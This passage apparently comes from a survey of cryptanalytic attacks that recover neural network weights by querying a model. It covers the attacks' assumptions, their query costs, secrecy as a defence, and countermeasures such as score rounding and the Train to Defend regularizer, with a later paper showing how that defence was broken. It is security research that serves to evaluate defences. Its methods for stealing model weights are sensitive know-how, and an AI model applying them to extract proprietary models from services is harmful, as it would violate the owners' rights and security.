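These attacks generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real numbers as inputs, and that the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Real services are more restrictive. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studied, which use 16-bit arithmetic. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour channel, far too few to represent the tiny input changes that the 2020 attack makes. Most of the attacks also assume fully connected layers, but many of the image defences discussed earlier used ResNets, which have skip connections.

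Some published extractions still use information that an outsider would not have. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) adapts the method to leaky ReLU, but several stages use gradients, hidden activations or true weights, so the paper calls its experiments "assisted extraction".

The number of queries is another obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, the 3 million queries of the first attack would cost about $7,000, and the label-only attack on six hidden layers would cost about $250 million. Square Attack often fools an undefended network within a few hundred queries, so an attacker who only wants adversarial examples has little reason to recover the weights first.

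### Secret weights as a defence

Extraction still weakens the case for relying on secrecy. Under the standard that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set in 2019, a defender may keep something secret only if nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of a small, fully connected ReLU network that returns exact scores fail that test. Nobody has shown this for large networks, but progress since 2020 gives little reason to count on their weights staying secret. Label-only extraction went from networks with four hidden nodes to networks with 96 in two years.

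Defences that change a network's output scores but not its predicted label don't help against extraction attacks that use only the label. Limiting the number of queries is more useful, since extracting even a six-layer network with 14,000 parameters took 106 billion queries.

### Countermeasures

Rounding the scores is the oldest countermeasure. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened an early extraction attack, though the attack still did far better than one that used only labels.

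Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested rounding against the 2020 attack on networks with 10 to 30 hidden nodes. The attack succeeded in eight of nine runs without rounding, but failed in all nine when scores were rounded to 32 bits, a change too small for customers to notice.

They then adapted the attack by taking the widest possible steps within a linear region, which also works on the rounded two-node network. On networks with one hidden layer, the adapted attack succeeded in all six runs at 20 bits, five of six at 18 and one of six at 16. They conclude that defending a network by rounding sacrifices some precision, although rounding to 16 bits changed the scores by only about five parts in a million. However, in a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the attack succeeded even at eight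 bits, so 16 bits may not be safe.

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first countermeasure designed for these attacks. They add a penalty during training that makes the nodes in a layer have similar weights. The nodes' creases should then almost coincide, so each measured change of slope combines the effects of several nodes. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the attack failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours, whereas it recovered unprotected ones in 14 minutes to four hours.

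The paper's worked example shows a weakness. It uses two nodes with identical weights and presents the mixed measurement as wrong. But if both nodes have weights (2, −1), any mixture of the two is still proportional to (2, −1), and the attacker can replace them with a single node.

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the creases of protected nodes were still far enough apart to measure separately. At the three smallest step sizes they tried, none of more than a million probes crossed two first-layer creases. The attack had failed because it treated two measurements as coming from the same node if about ten of the 784 weights matched. When Wu and colleagues compared all the weights and the bias instead, they recovered the first layer of all six protected networks, up to sign. They did not attempt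 the later layers, but Kurian and Aysu had recommended protecting only the first. According to Wu and colleagues, this was the only defence people still believed effective.

### Noisy, quantised and discontinuous activations

Noman and colleagues also rounded the network's weights. The 2020 attack still worked at 16 bits, because a network with rounded weights still has creases, and failed only at eight bits. There appear to be no published tests of extraction against noisy hidden layers, quantised activations, JumpReLU or k-winners-take-all.

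Adding jumps to the nodes' outputs seems unlikely to protect the weights by itself. A JumpReLU node's output jumps where its weighted sum reaches the threshold κ, and an attacker who sees the network's scores should find that jump more easily than the change of slope in an ordinary ReLU. The attacker could still use the jump's position to recover the node's weights up to scale and sign. Under k-winners-take-all, a jump occurs where two nodes have equal sums, so its position would reveal only the difference between their weights, and the attacker would still have to work out each node's weights separately.

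Noise should be a bigger obstacle than rounding. The 2020 attack detects creases from differences of about 10⁻⁸ in the score. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, an attacker would have to repeat every query 25 trillion times to average it down to that level. Wider steps would reduce that number, as they did for rounding, but they work only while the input stays within one linear region.
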